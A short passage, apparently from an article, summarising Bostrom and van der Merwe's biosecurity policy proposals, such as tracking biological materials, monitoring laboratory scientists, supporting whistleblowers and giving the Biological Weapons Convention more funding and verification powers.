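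Besides restricting access to DNA synthesis, Bostrom recommended tracking important biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories and making it easier for whistleblowers to report abuse. Such measures affect thousands or perhaps millions of people instead of billions, and they depend much less on a government's honesty. Almost half a century after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, Bostrom and van der Merwe also wanted governments to give it more money and the power to verify compliance.
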